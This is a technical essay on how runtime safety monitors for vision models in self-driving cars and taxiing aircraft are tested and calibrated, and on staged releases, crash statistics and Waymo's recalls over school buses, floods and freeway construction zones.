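Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that a safety monitor should be tested on whether it rejects the model's wrong answers, not on whether it can separate images like the training data from other kinds of images. Researchers often use the second test, but a model can be right about an unfamiliar image and wrong about a familiar one.

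One network that sorts small photographs into ten classes is right on 93.7% of ordinary test images and 55.2% of strongly brightened ones. Suppose a perfect detector of unfamiliar images receives 10,000 of each. It rejects all the brightened images, including 5,520 that the network classified correctly, and accepts all the ordinary ones, including 630 that the network misclassified. It therefore catches 4,480 of the network's 5,110 errors, or 88%.

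Even that figure is inflated, because half the images in the example are unfamiliar. If only 1 image in 100 is brightened, the same perfect detector catches just 7% of the errors, since nearly all the errors then occur on familiar images.

Guérin and colleagues simulated perfect detectors of unfamiliar images in 54 scenarios. When the unfamiliar images showed classes that the network had never learned, and so had to get wrong, the perfect detector still missed more than 7% of all errors in at least half the cases. It did worse when the images were altered or adversarial. They also compared six real monitors, whose ranking depended on the test. Outside-the-Box, which records ranges of neuron values, caught the largest share of errors but not the largest share of unfamiliar images. A simple version of it caught 77% of errors instead of 75%, with almost no loss of precision, when its definition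 of "normal" excluded the training images that the network got wrong.

A monitor that looks reasonable can perform poorly. In *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, a companion paper by some of the same researchers, Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022) tested two monitors on a small image classifier. The monitors' scores imply that one based on an autoencoder caught 57% of the errors but also rejected 45% of the correct answers. The other, based on the classifier's own features, caught 23% of the errors and rejected 23% of the correct answers, so it did no better than rejecting images at random.

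More recent work uses this distinction. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, a 2024 study of how to choose monitor thresholds, counts a monitor as good if it rejects wrong predictions, whether or not the input is familiar. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which applies monitors to aircraft landing, defines a model's scope as the inputs on which it is acceptably accurate. This definition suits position estimates, which are never exactly right, but engineers first have to decide how large an error the controller can tolerate.

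It still matters whether an input is familiar. If snow is outside the operational design domain, the team has no evidence about how often the detector fails in it, which is a good reason to use the fallback in snow even if the detector's current answer is probably right.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a detector is wrong on 0.1% of images. A monitor catches 90% of these errors and raises a false alarm on 5% of the correct images. A million images then give these results:

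| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector wrong | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Detector right | 49,950 | 949,050 | 999,000 |
| Total | 50,850 | 949,150 | 1,000,000 |

About 98% of the alarms are false, and one error in ten still goes undetected. At ten images a second, the car gets an alarm every two seconds on average.

The cause is the low base rate of errors. Correct images outnumber errors by 999 to 1, so alarms on a small percentage of the correct images far outnumber alarms on a large percentage of the errors. Improving the detector raises the proportion of alarms that are false, to 99.8% if it errs on only 0.01% of images. For half the alarms to be genuine in the original example, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.09%.

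False alarms can also cause harm. A car that brakes hard for no reason may be hit from behind, and a driver who has heard many false warnings may ignore a real one.

### How long to wait before acting

A common remedy is to act only after several alarms in a row, which filters out brief false alarms but delays the response. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 25 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, and the detector misses them. Braking at 6 m/s², the car needs 16 metres to stop, so it has to start braking within 0.64 seconds. If the brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond, the monitor has 0.34 seconds, enough for four images.

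The table uses the detection and false alarm rates from the previous example and assumes that each image is independent.

| Alarms required in a row | False alarms per hour | Chance of acting within four images of an error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,710 | 99.99% |
| 2 | 86 | 97% |
| 3 | 4.3 | 80% |
| 4 | 0.2 | 66% |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0% |

None of these rules is good enough. Requiring three alarms still makes the car brake unnecessarily four times an hour and misses one error in five. Requiring five almost eliminates false alarms, but the car always reacts too late.

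Driving more slowly changes the choice of alarm rule, because at 30 km/h the car needs less than 6 metres to stop, which leaves the monitor 2 seconds, or about 20 images. A rule that requires five alarms in a row would then act in time on 99% of errors, with one false alarm in roughly 94 hours. The speed limit in the operational design domain therefore partly determines how good the monitor has to be.

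In practice, alarms tend to come in runs, as missed signs do. A low sun may trigger the monitor for a whole minute, and waiting for five images does not prevent a false alarm that lasts for 600 images. The team should therefore run the complete rule on recorded drives and count the false alarms per hour and the dangerous encounters caught in time.

### Measuring what the monitor is worth

Guerin and colleagues define three measures of a monitor's effect on the whole system. S is a score for safety and M a score for getting the job done, both averaged over the test:

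safety gain = S(with monitor) − S(without monitor)
residual hazard = S(with perfect perception) − S(with monitor)
availability cost = M(without monitor) − M(with monitor)

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the danger that was there before anyone installed the monitor.

They calculated these measures for a simulated car with a pedestrian detector and an emergency brake. In every run, a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars. They ran this scenario 53 times with different kinds of image damage, such as smoke, sun flare and noise. Their monitor stopped the car if the image lost contrast or if a detection appeared too suddenly to be plausible.

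Without the monitor, 15% of the runs ended in a collision, which is about 8 of the 53. The monitor prevented about half of these. Counting each collision as a loss of one point gives

safety gain = (8 − 4) / 53 = 0.075
residual hazard = (4 − 0) / 53 = 0.075

The availability cost was 0.8, because the monitor cut the time the car spent moving by 80%. A monitor that kept the car parked would have had no residual hazard, so a supplier who reports only the safety figures leaves out how much the monitor restricts the car's use.

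The same monitor looked much better when the researchers scored individual images. It caught three quarters of the images with a detection error (safety gain 0.187, residual hazard 0.060) and wrongly rejected only 6.5% of all images (availability cost 0.065). But a single alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run, and a quarter of the images raised one, so the car rarely got far.

Availability would fall less in ordinary driving, because the researchers damaged the images on purpose and didn't let the car start again. The comparison is still a strong reason to distrust per-image scores for monitors.

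### What the system does after an alarm

An alarm is useful only if the system has something safer to do. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) builds on the Simplex architecture, which can switch control from a capable but unverified controller to a backup. Engineers normally have to verify the backup in advance. The paper replaces that requirement with checks during operation, which lets engineers use backups that are too complex to verify.

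A backup must not depend on the perception that has failed. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, describe a delivery drone that loses its camera-based perception. It can still measure its speed and tilt, so it can land, but it might come down on a busy road. Their planner calculates a normal plan and a fallback plan together, and the drone takes the next step only if the fallback would still end somewhere safe. In simulation, the drone slowed down before the road and crossed only after finding a plan that let it land on the far side. A drone that planned its fallback only after the failure came down in the road.

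Cars have several possible fallbacks, which suit different situations:

- **Slowing down** is the mildest. A false alarm costs little, and a car that slows from 50 to 30 km/h cuts its braking distance from 16 metres to 6.
- **Stopping** works well on an empty taxiway but is dangerous in a motorway lane or on a level crossing.
- **A simpler controller** can keep the vehicle moving if it has another source of information, such as satellite positioning.
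- **A human** can resolve situations that no rule covers, but needs time. In three seconds at 50 km/h, a car travels 42 metres, so this works best once the car has slowed or stopped. People can also be wrong, as a remote assistant was when a driverless car asked about a school bus.

A team can combine these by responding more strongly as the evidence gets stronger. The car might ease off the accelerator at the first alarm and brake hard only after the third.

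Sometimes the fallback is more dangerous than the error. Guerin and colleagues also tested a monitor for drones that must make an emergency landing. It rejects landing sites that appear to contain a road or a building, and if no site remains, the drone opens a parachute where it is. The monitor caught about 80% of the unsafe sites but removed only a third of the danger, because rejecting a good site could leave the drone with only the parachute.

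### Keeping an aircraft on the runway

Researchers have studied monitors and fallbacks together in aircraft taxiing. TaxiNet, a neural network in an experimental Boeing system, uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and the angle between its heading and that line. An ordinary controller then steers the aircraft back towards the line.

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, added a monitor that checks the activity of TaxiNet's neurons against rules associated with large errors. If an image fails, the system takes another, and it aborts after a set number of consecutive failures. Of 11,108 test images, 9,125 passed. TaxiNet classified the heading correctly, using three broad classes, for 70% of all the images and 76% of those that passed.

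That improvement is modest. The published counts imply that the monitor rejected only 34% of the images with a wrong heading, and that 42% of the images it rejected had a correct heading. In a mathematical model of the whole system, the monitor still lowered the probability that the aircraft would leave the taxiway. The model treats repeated images as independent, so it gives three failed checks in a row a probability of only 0.6%. In low sun, the system would probably abort more often than that.

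Sinha and colleagues studied the same task in a flight simulator with their own network, trained only on clear mornings. In 20 runs without a monitor, rain began after 20 seconds, and the aircraft left the runway every time. They then added an autoencoder as the monitor and braking to a stop as the fallback. In a separate test with mixed weather, the aircraft never left the runway. More than 80% of the runs that the monitor stopped would otherwise have left the runway, so few stops were unnecessary.

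Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024), in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, calculated which combinations of starting position, heading, time of day and cloud would cause an aircraft using TaxiNet to leave the runway within ten seconds. They then trained a monitor to recognise images from those starting states.

| Experiment | Without a monitor | With a monitor and fallback |
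|---|---|---|
| Sinha and colleagues, rain in every run | 20 of 20 runs left the runway | Not part of this test |
| Sinha and colleagues, mixed weather | Over 80% of the stopped runs would have left it | No run left it |
| Chakraborty and colleagues, range of starting states | 25.75% of states led off it | 14.83% of states led off it |

The researchers included starting states close to the edge and headings up to 30 degrees off, so the percentages in the last row are not rates for normal taxiing. Some of those states leave too little room to recover. The fallback also braked gently, reducing the speed by 0.01 m/s for each image that raised an alarm. At 25 images a second, the aircraft would take 20 seconds and 50 metres to stop from 5 m/s. Harder braking might have saved more runs.

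The results also show that wrong outputs are not always harmful. From some starting states, TaxiNet made large errors but the controller recovered, while from others a small error grew until the aircraft left the runway. A monitor that learned to predict large errors would therefore have raised alarms in the wrong places. Disagreement among an ensemble of five TaxiNets was no better as a warning, because all five agreed on a wrong answer in some dangerous states and disagreed in some harmless ones.

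### Testing the monitor and setting its threshold

Most monitors produce a score, and the team has to choose the threshold that triggers an alarm. The team can use ordinary images to find out how many false alarms a threshold will cause, but it needs examples of errors to find out how many the monitor will catch. Many of these examples come from outside the operational design domain, so a team that left heavy snow out of its training images still has to collect snow images for the monitor.

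Natural errors are scarce. By the 3/n rule, catching 30 out of 30 errors supports a claim that the monitor misses fewer than 10%. But if the detector errs on 0.1% of images, testers need about 30,000 labelled images to find 30 errors. They therefore often create errors by damaging images, which can make the monitor look better than it is if artificial damage is easier to detect than natural causes of error. Cheng and colleagues criticise their own demonstration for this kind of weakness, because its only unfamiliar images were pictures of clothes.

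A method called conformal calibration makes the most of a small number of errors. The team records the monitor's score at the start of each perception failure and sets the threshold so that most of these failures would have raised an alarm. In the version by Sinha and colleagues, the chance of missing a new failure is at most

δ + 1/(m + 1) + D

Here δ is the team's target miss rate, m is the number of recorded failures, and D measures how much the failures in service differ from the recorded ones. With 99 recorded failures, the middle term is 1 percentage point. With 19, it is 5 points, so a team that could accept only 5% in total would have to set δ to zero and let the alarm sound constantly. Sinha and colleagues needed only 100 calibration runs, compared with 40,000 images to train the network.

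D is the weak point because nobody can calculate it for conditions that have not yet occurred. For example, Chakraborty and colleagues set their monitor's threshold to catch 99.5% of failures, using images taken in the morning and at night at three airports, and then tested it on clear evenings at five airports.

| Airport | In the monitor's training data | Failures caught | Images judged correctly |
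|---|---|---|---|
| Grant County | Yes | 99.5% | 90.5% |
| Atlanta | Yes | 99.9% | 94.3% |
| Eielson | Yes | 99.2% | 98.8% |
| Newark | No | 98.1% | 89.0% |
| San Francisco | No | 99.9% | 72.3% |

At Newark the monitor missed nearly four times as many failures as intended. At San Francisco it caught almost all of them but misclassified more than a quarter of the images, mostly by raising false alarms. Adding images from the test conditions to the calibration set raised the share of failures caught at Newark to 98.7% but lowered the share of images classified correctly to 84.8%. Changing the threshold can reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other, so the team has to improve the monitor itself to reduce both.

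The independent testers should withhold some failures from the monitor's developers, as they do with verification data for the detector. They should also test the component with the monitor running, because the extra computation takes time. Adding the monitor and fallback slowed Chakraborty and colleagues' system from 33 images a second to 25.

### When the monitor and the model fail together

One of the test runways had yellow lines that confused TaxiNet. The monitor didn't predict these failures well, because none of the runways in its training data had yellow lines. A monitor that uses the same camera as the model, or learns from similar images, is likely to have some of the same blind spots.

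An average detection rate can hide a type of error that the monitor usually misses. Suppose that of 1,000 errors by a pedestrian detector, glare causes 900 and open umbrellas cause 100. The monitor catches 98% of the glare errors but only 18% of the umbrella errors, for an overall rate of 90%. Of the 100 errors it misses, 82 involve umbrellas. In a wetter city with five times as many umbrella errors and the same number of glare errors, the overall rate falls to 69%. Waiting for several alarms in a row before acting would catch even fewer umbrella errors, because the monitor seldom raises even one alarm for a person with an umbrella.

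The best protection is a monitor that works differently from the model. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) describes a taxiing demonstration with several monitors based on traditional algorithms that engineers can verify. Some monitors can check the aircraft's position on the runway directly, without evaluating the network. Cofer's *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* reports that the demonstration system stayed safe despite defects in the learned component.

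Collins Aerospace also notes that the monitor and the backup may be as hard to verify as the component they protect. On a runway they can be simple, because the edges don't move and satellite positioning can show where the aircraft is. A car has no equally simple instrument for detecting a person standing on a crossing. Lidar can help, since it doesn't depend on daylight, but thick fog can block both the lidar and the camera.

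Adding monitors also increases false alarms. Two independent monitors that each miss 10% of errors together miss only 1%, but if each has a false alarm rate of 5%, the combined rate is almost 10%. If both monitors miss errors involving umbrellas, the second adds false alarms and the car still misses a pedestrian carrying one. Because neither monitor raises an alarm for this fault in any one car, it may be visible only in trends across the whole fleet.

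## Releasing in stages and correcting faults found in the field

All the cars in a fleet run the same model, so a fault such as the one with umbrellas is already in every car by the time developers notice it in trends across the fleet. Developers limit the harm by releasing a system in stages, so that at first only a few cars, or only cars with a human at the wheel, encounter new conditions.

### Four steps onto the road

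In silent running, also called shadow mode, the new component receives live sensor data in a car that another system or a human is driving. The team logs its outputs without using them to control the car, then examines the cases where they differ from what the active system did. This provides many real inputs at almost no risk, but the test is open-loop, so a planner that would wander out of its lane can look fine in the log, as Ul Haq and colleagues' steering networks did.

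In supervised driving, the new component controls the car while a trained driver watches. This tests the component in a closed loop, but the driver prevents many of the failures the team wants to count, so the team has to simulate what would have happened after each takeover. The number of takeovers is a poor measure by itself because a nervous driver takes over more often than a calm one.

Then come a small fleet without drivers and, if it does well, more cars, more streets, higher speeds and worse weather.

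| Step | Evidence needed to begin | Signs that should reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running | The frozen component has passed its offline tests and runs on the car's computer without slowing the active system | Missed people, or plans that would have led to a collision |
| Supervised driving | Dangerous disagreements are rare over a planned number of encounters, and the team can explain each one | Takeovers that end in a crash when simulated, or failures that the driver notices late |
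| Small driverless fleet | The component meets its safety target, and the fallback and remote assistance work in tests | A serious crash to which the component contributed, or a rising rate of near misses or broken traffic rules |
| Wider conditions | Event rates in the small fleet match the predictions, and the component has passed new offline tests for the new conditions | Higher event rates in the new conditions, or many cars failing at once |

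The team should set numerical thresholds for these criteria before each step begins, because a company that has just opened a service will be reluctant to close it. The team also needs a practical way to reverse a step, such as an earlier release that still works or a map that can exclude streets.

The early stages of a release can be slow. Waymo drove 74,000 driverless miles in Phoenix in 2020 and 20.9 million in 2024, according to *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026).

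Updates can go through a shorter version of the same sequence. Suppose a fleet drives 4 million miles a week and the team installs an update on 5% of the cars, which cover 200,000 miles. A new fault that occurs once in 100,000 miles has an 86% chance of appearing in the first week, and it causes about two events instead of the 40 expected if the whole fleet had the update. A fault that occurs once in 2 million miles has only a 10% chance of appearing that week, so it will probably reach the whole fleet.

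Enlarging a fleet creates a new operating condition. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) describes a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, when many Waymo cars stopped at dark traffic lights and jammed major intersections. Ten cars doing the same would have caused only minor disruption, and people would have learned little from it.

### How much miles can prove

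The 3/n rule applies to miles as well as to encounters. In a 2016 study for the RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock applied it to road deaths, which then occurred in the United States about 1.09 times per 100 million miles:

n = 3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet must drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher than the human average. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than 12 years to cover that distance. Measuring the rate to within 20% requires data on about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles of driving at the human rate.

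Waymo says its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The zero-failure test no longer applies, because Waymo cars have been involved in fatal crashes. Zipper reported two in January 2026, though the company was not directly responsible for either. Using a published total of about 127 million miles and citing Matthew Raifman, a researcher at Berkeley, he calculated a higher death rate than the human average of about one per 80 million miles.

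That total was out of date. By the end of 2025 the cars had driven 170.7 million miles, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), and two deaths over that distance would be slightly below the human average. Two deaths are also too few to prove anything. Over 127 million miles, a fleet exactly as safe as the average human driver would have 1.6 deaths on average, and would have two or more 47% of the time. The comparison is also unfair to Waymo. If two cars collide and one person dies, the national death rate includes the miles driven by both cars, whereas Waymo's rate includes only the miles driven by its own car.

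Phil Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon, told Zipper that a clear comparison would take about 2 billion miles. Human drivers would average 25 deaths over that distance, so a fleet with 16 or fewer could be called safer with 95% confidence.

No release is likely to stay in use that long. Waymo's cars drove roughly 4 million miles a week in the first half of 2026, so a release that lasted two months at that pace would cover about 35 million miles. Even if no one died, those miles would show only that the release's death rate is below one per 12 million miles, which is nearly seven times the human average. Koopman wants companies to "reset the odometer" after major updates. Doing so strictly would leave too few miles to draw conclusions about deaths, but never doing so could let years of good driving by earlier releases mask a bad update.

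### Counting what the team already knows

Bayesian statistics offers a way between these extremes. The team starts with a probability that the system is unsafe, based on its earlier evidence, and updates it as the miles add up:

P(unsafe | no deaths) = u · e^(−bn) / [u · e^(−bn) + (1 − u) · e^(−gn)]

Here u is the starting probability that the system is unsafe, n is the number of miles driven, and b and g are the death rates per mile of an unsafe and a safe system.

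Suppose a safe system causes one death per 800 million miles and an unsafe one causes one per 40 million. If a team concludes from offline tests that its system has a 10% chance of being unsafe, 100 million miles without a death reduce that chance to 1%. A team that started at 50% would still be at 8.5% after the same result, and would need about 193 million miles without a death to reach 1%. The offline tests therefore save about 93 million miles of driving.

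Critics have a point when they object that the people who built the system usually choose the starting probability. Offline tests that left out umbrellas will also make everyone too confident in the same way. The result also depends on the assumed death rates. If an unsafe system is as bad as the average human, at one death per 80 million miles, the same 100 million miles reduce the team's 10% only to 3.5%. A cautious analyst therefore sets the unsafe rate just above the acceptable limit, where it is hardest to rule out, and repeats the calculation with several starting probabilities. If the decision to release changes with the starting probability, the evidence is too weak.

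The method can also give partial credit for miles driven with earlier software, for instance by counting 100 million old miles as 50 million. There is no formula for the discount because it depends on what the update changed, which engineers have to work out for each behaviour.

### Waymo's crash record

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a company needs far fewer miles to compare injury crashes than to compare fatal ones. Waymo publishes the comparison below for its 271.3 million miles.

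| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The top row implies about three crashes where human drivers would have had 58. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be from about 85% to 99%, which is large even at the low end.

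The crash counts come from reports that companies must file with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and they include crashes that were someone else's fault. For the benchmark, Waymo uses police-reported crashes and mileage from the same areas, leaving out freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes, which avoids the mismatch in the death figures above. It also assumes that human drivers fail to report 32% of injury crashes. Without this correction, the human injury rate would be about 2.56 per million miles and the reduction 74% instead of 82%.

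The gains vary by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would have had 404, but they had 88 front-to-rear crashes, where human drivers would have had 169. A finding by Teoh and colleagues probably explains the smaller reduction in front-to-rear crashes. Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often.

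Teoh and colleagues work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US car insurers fund, so their study is a useful check on Waymo's own. They started with 1,692 crash reports from several companies for 2021 to 2024, and had 736 crashes left after removing duplicates, incidents on private property and other irrelevant cases. All three researchers read the descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. Driverless Waymo cars had 64 crashes that met this test in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers.

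IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) also reports 81% fewer injury crashes, close to Waymo's own figure. The overall crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures count different crashes, but the benchmark probably also contributes to the gap, because Teoh and colleagues compared Waymo with the average for the whole urban area, including its quieter parts.

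### Objections to the comparison

About half of Waymo's miles in California are driven without a passenger, so there is nobody in the car to injure on those miles. Koopman told Zipper that, for this reason, he would expect robotaxis to do only a third as much harm to their occupants as ordinary taxis. Waymo responds that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, and that airbags fire whether or not the car is empty. Since airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes, empty seats can't explain most of the difference.

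Henry Liu, who directs a vehicle-testing centre at the University of Michigan, objects that Waymo has driven mostly on urban streets with limits of 35 miles an hour or less. Leaving freeways out of the benchmark partly addresses this objection, but the results then don't apply to freeways. Crash rates are also higher late at night, and Waymo couldn't adjust for the time of day because the human mileage data are annual averages.

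The average human driver is also a low standard, since the average includes drunk drivers and old cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* reports that over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury insurance claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent cars. Newer cars therefore explain little of the gap. No equivalent figure exists for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles they drive.

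However, a New York report found that Waymo did worse than professional drivers, with a rate of crashes causing serious injury or death 1.5 times that of the city's ride-hail drivers. The newsletter Changing Lanes points out that a single incident makes up a third of the evidence for this. If the evidence consists of three crashes, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 4.4 because of chance alone.

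The lack of data from other companies is harder to fix. US companies have to report crashes but not miles, and IIHS could calculate rates only for Waymo, which publishes its mileage voluntarily. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) concludes that the public has no common measure for comparing safety claims. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the need for mileage by comparing the mix of crash types. This can reveal an unusual weakness, but it can't detect a higher crash rate across all types, because doubling every type of crash leaves the mix unchanged. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) notes that even with mileage data, the result depends on how well the benchmark matches the fleet's roads and conditions.

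These objections affect the size of Waymo's advantage more than its direction. Police reports, insurance claims and the IIHS study point to far fewer injury crashes on the city streets that Waymo serves. But the figures pool every software release, so they can't show whether a recent update made the cars worse at something that rarely causes a crash. Waymo acknowledges that separating the figures by release would weaken the statistics.

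### Driving on past school buses

Waymo's driverless software release of 20 August 2025 introduced a fault in how its cars responded to school buses. US drivers must generally stay stopped for a school bus while its red lights flash and its stop arm is out, because children may be crossing. Waymo's cars had features that kept them from blocking priority vehicles such as buses. The release changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. Afterwards, a car that was stopping or had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on too early.

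This account comes from the recall report that Waymo filed with the regulator, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which also gives most of these dates:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo produces the release with the changed prediction method |
| Mid-September | The release goes to most of the fleet |
| 22 September | A car slows to 5 miles an hour for a school bus, then proceeds before the stop arm is in; field monitoring picks this up |
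| October | Engineers investigate a rising rate of such events and find the behaviour |
| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee decides to issue a fix outside the normal release schedule |
| 5 to 17 November | The fix reaches all affected cars in stages |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall report, which covers 3,067 vehicles |

The event on 22 September was the first that Waymo later traced to this fault. Field monitoring found it without a crash or a police citation. It happened about a week after wide release, though the software had been in more limited use since August. This timing is to be expected when a fault is too rare for a small fleet to reveal.

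The correction was slower. Waymo took 38 days from the first known event to decide on a fix and another 18 to finish installing it. During that time its cars received 12 citations linked to the fault, but had no collisions. The recall report mentions no limits on driving near school buses in the meantime.

NHTSA had opened an investigation on 17 October, after a media report about a Waymo car in Atlanta. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes how the car stopped, then drove round the front of the bus near students who were getting off. The incident also happened on 22 September, but the filings don't establish whether it was the event that Waymo's monitoring found. NHTSA knew of only one incident but judged that others were likely, because the fleet was driving about 2 million miles a week. This was sound reasoning about a systematic fault, and Waymo's later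 report confirmed the judgement.

Before the recall, the school district in Austin demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon. In a memo of 20 November, quoted in School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, the district counted five violations since a letter from Waymo on 5 November. When Waymo announced the recall, it said that its recent fixes were sufficient and that it would not suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

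### What happened after the fix

On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up students. It was the first vehicle to stop, and several human drivers went past. The car then sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. There was no crash. This preliminary account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents and had not yet determined the probable cause.

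By that account, the event seems different from the fault in the recall, because the car sent a sensible question to a remote assistant, who gave the wrong answer. Remote assistants are part of the system, so a team should test them as well as the software, with the same video, prompt and time pressure as in service. If the assistants answer 300 realistic questions about school buses without a dangerous mistake, the 3/n rule supports a rate of such mistakes below 1%.

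By mid-January the Austin district had counted 24 violations. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. In the notice, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), NHTSA says that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified came after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo finished installing the fix. NHTSA will examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents, as Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) also reports. St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026) also reports Waymo's reply that it had significantly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March.

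Most of the incidents came after the fix, but that does not show whether the rate per mile rose or fell, because NHTSA has kept the total confidential and the two periods differ greatly in length. The fleet drove perhaps 18 million miles from mid-September to 17 November 2025, and about 110 million from then to the end of June 2026. The rate fell by about three quarters if 60% of the incidents came after the fix, but rose by almost half if 90% did.

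The best measure is violations per encounter with a stopped school bus, not per mile, because the cars meet few school buses at night or in the summer holidays. NHTSA asked Waymo in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) how many such encounters each car had had, but the answer isn't public. Citations are a weak substitute, since the event that Waymo's monitoring found in September 2025 didn't lead to one.

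The later incidents show that the cars kept passing stopped school buses after the fix, whatever the reason. The recall report concerns one cause, a car that drives on because it seems to be in the way. In its questions to Waymo, NHTSA defined the behaviour much more broadly, as passing a bus that is preparing to load, loading or finishing loading, or that has its stop arm out. If a team tests a fix only against the cause it has found, the test can succeed while the cars still pass school buses for other reasons.

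### Limiting where the cars drive

Waymo acted differently in two recalls in 2026. In one, it restricted when and where its cars could drive before it had a software remedy. On 20 April, an empty car on a 40-mile-an-hour road detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in anyway. The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to stop its cars from driving at times and in places where faster roads were more likely to flood. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles. NHTSA's letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), describes the software remedy as still in development.

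The other recall concerned freeway construction zones. In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars detected and responded to closures. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving again until it had found and dealt with the root causes. Waymo began installing new software on 16 June and resumed freeway driving on 25 June, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) confirms that the restriction was in force while the remedy was still in development.

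| Fault | First event in the recall report | Operating limits | Software remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses | 22 September 2025 | None mentioned | 5 to 17 November 2025 |
| Flooded roads | 20 April 2026 | From the same day | In development on 11 May 2026 |
| Freeway construction | 11 April 2026 | In April, and again from 19 May | 16 to 29 June 2026 |

Narrowing the operational design domain is the fastest correction because it doesn't require anyone to understand the fault. It suits hazards that a company can locate in advance, such as flood-prone roads. School buses are harder to avoid by map because they stop on ordinary streets all over a city, but they run at known hours. Under the Austin district's proposal, Waymo would have lost about eight hours of service each school day. Deciding whether that was too much to give up for eight weeks requires a judgement about risk to children.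 A company should set its rule for such judgements before it has a popular service to protect.

The freeway case shows the risk of lifting restrictions too early. The first set of restrictions ended once measures aimed at closures were in place, and a related failure followed in another region within a month. The second set was to end once the root causes were found, which was a better condition. A team can strengthen it by also requiring the corrected software to pass tests that vary the location, the cone layout and the other traffic.

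### Signs that come before a crash

Crashes are too rare to reveal a bad update quickly. At 4 million miles a week, an update that doubled a death rate of one per 80 million miles would cause one extra death in 20 weeks. Teams therefore track leading indicators, events that occur more often than crashes and tend to precede them, such as late braking, broken traffic rules, runtime-monitor alarms, use of the fallback and requests to remote assistants.

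Suppose a fleet meets 10,000 stopped school buses a week and normally brakes late for 10 of them. The team sets an alarm to go off if the fleet brakes late for 18 or more in a week. In a normal week, the chance of an alarm is 1.4%. If an update doubles the rate of late braking, the chance is 70% in the first week and 91% within two weeks. But if the team tracks 200 such indicators, it will average about three false alarms a week.

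Releasing an update in stages makes the indicators more useful, because the cars still waiting for it provide a comparison from the same week, with the same weather and school timetable. The company should choose at random which cars get the update first. If it starts with cars in its easiest city, the update will look better than it is.

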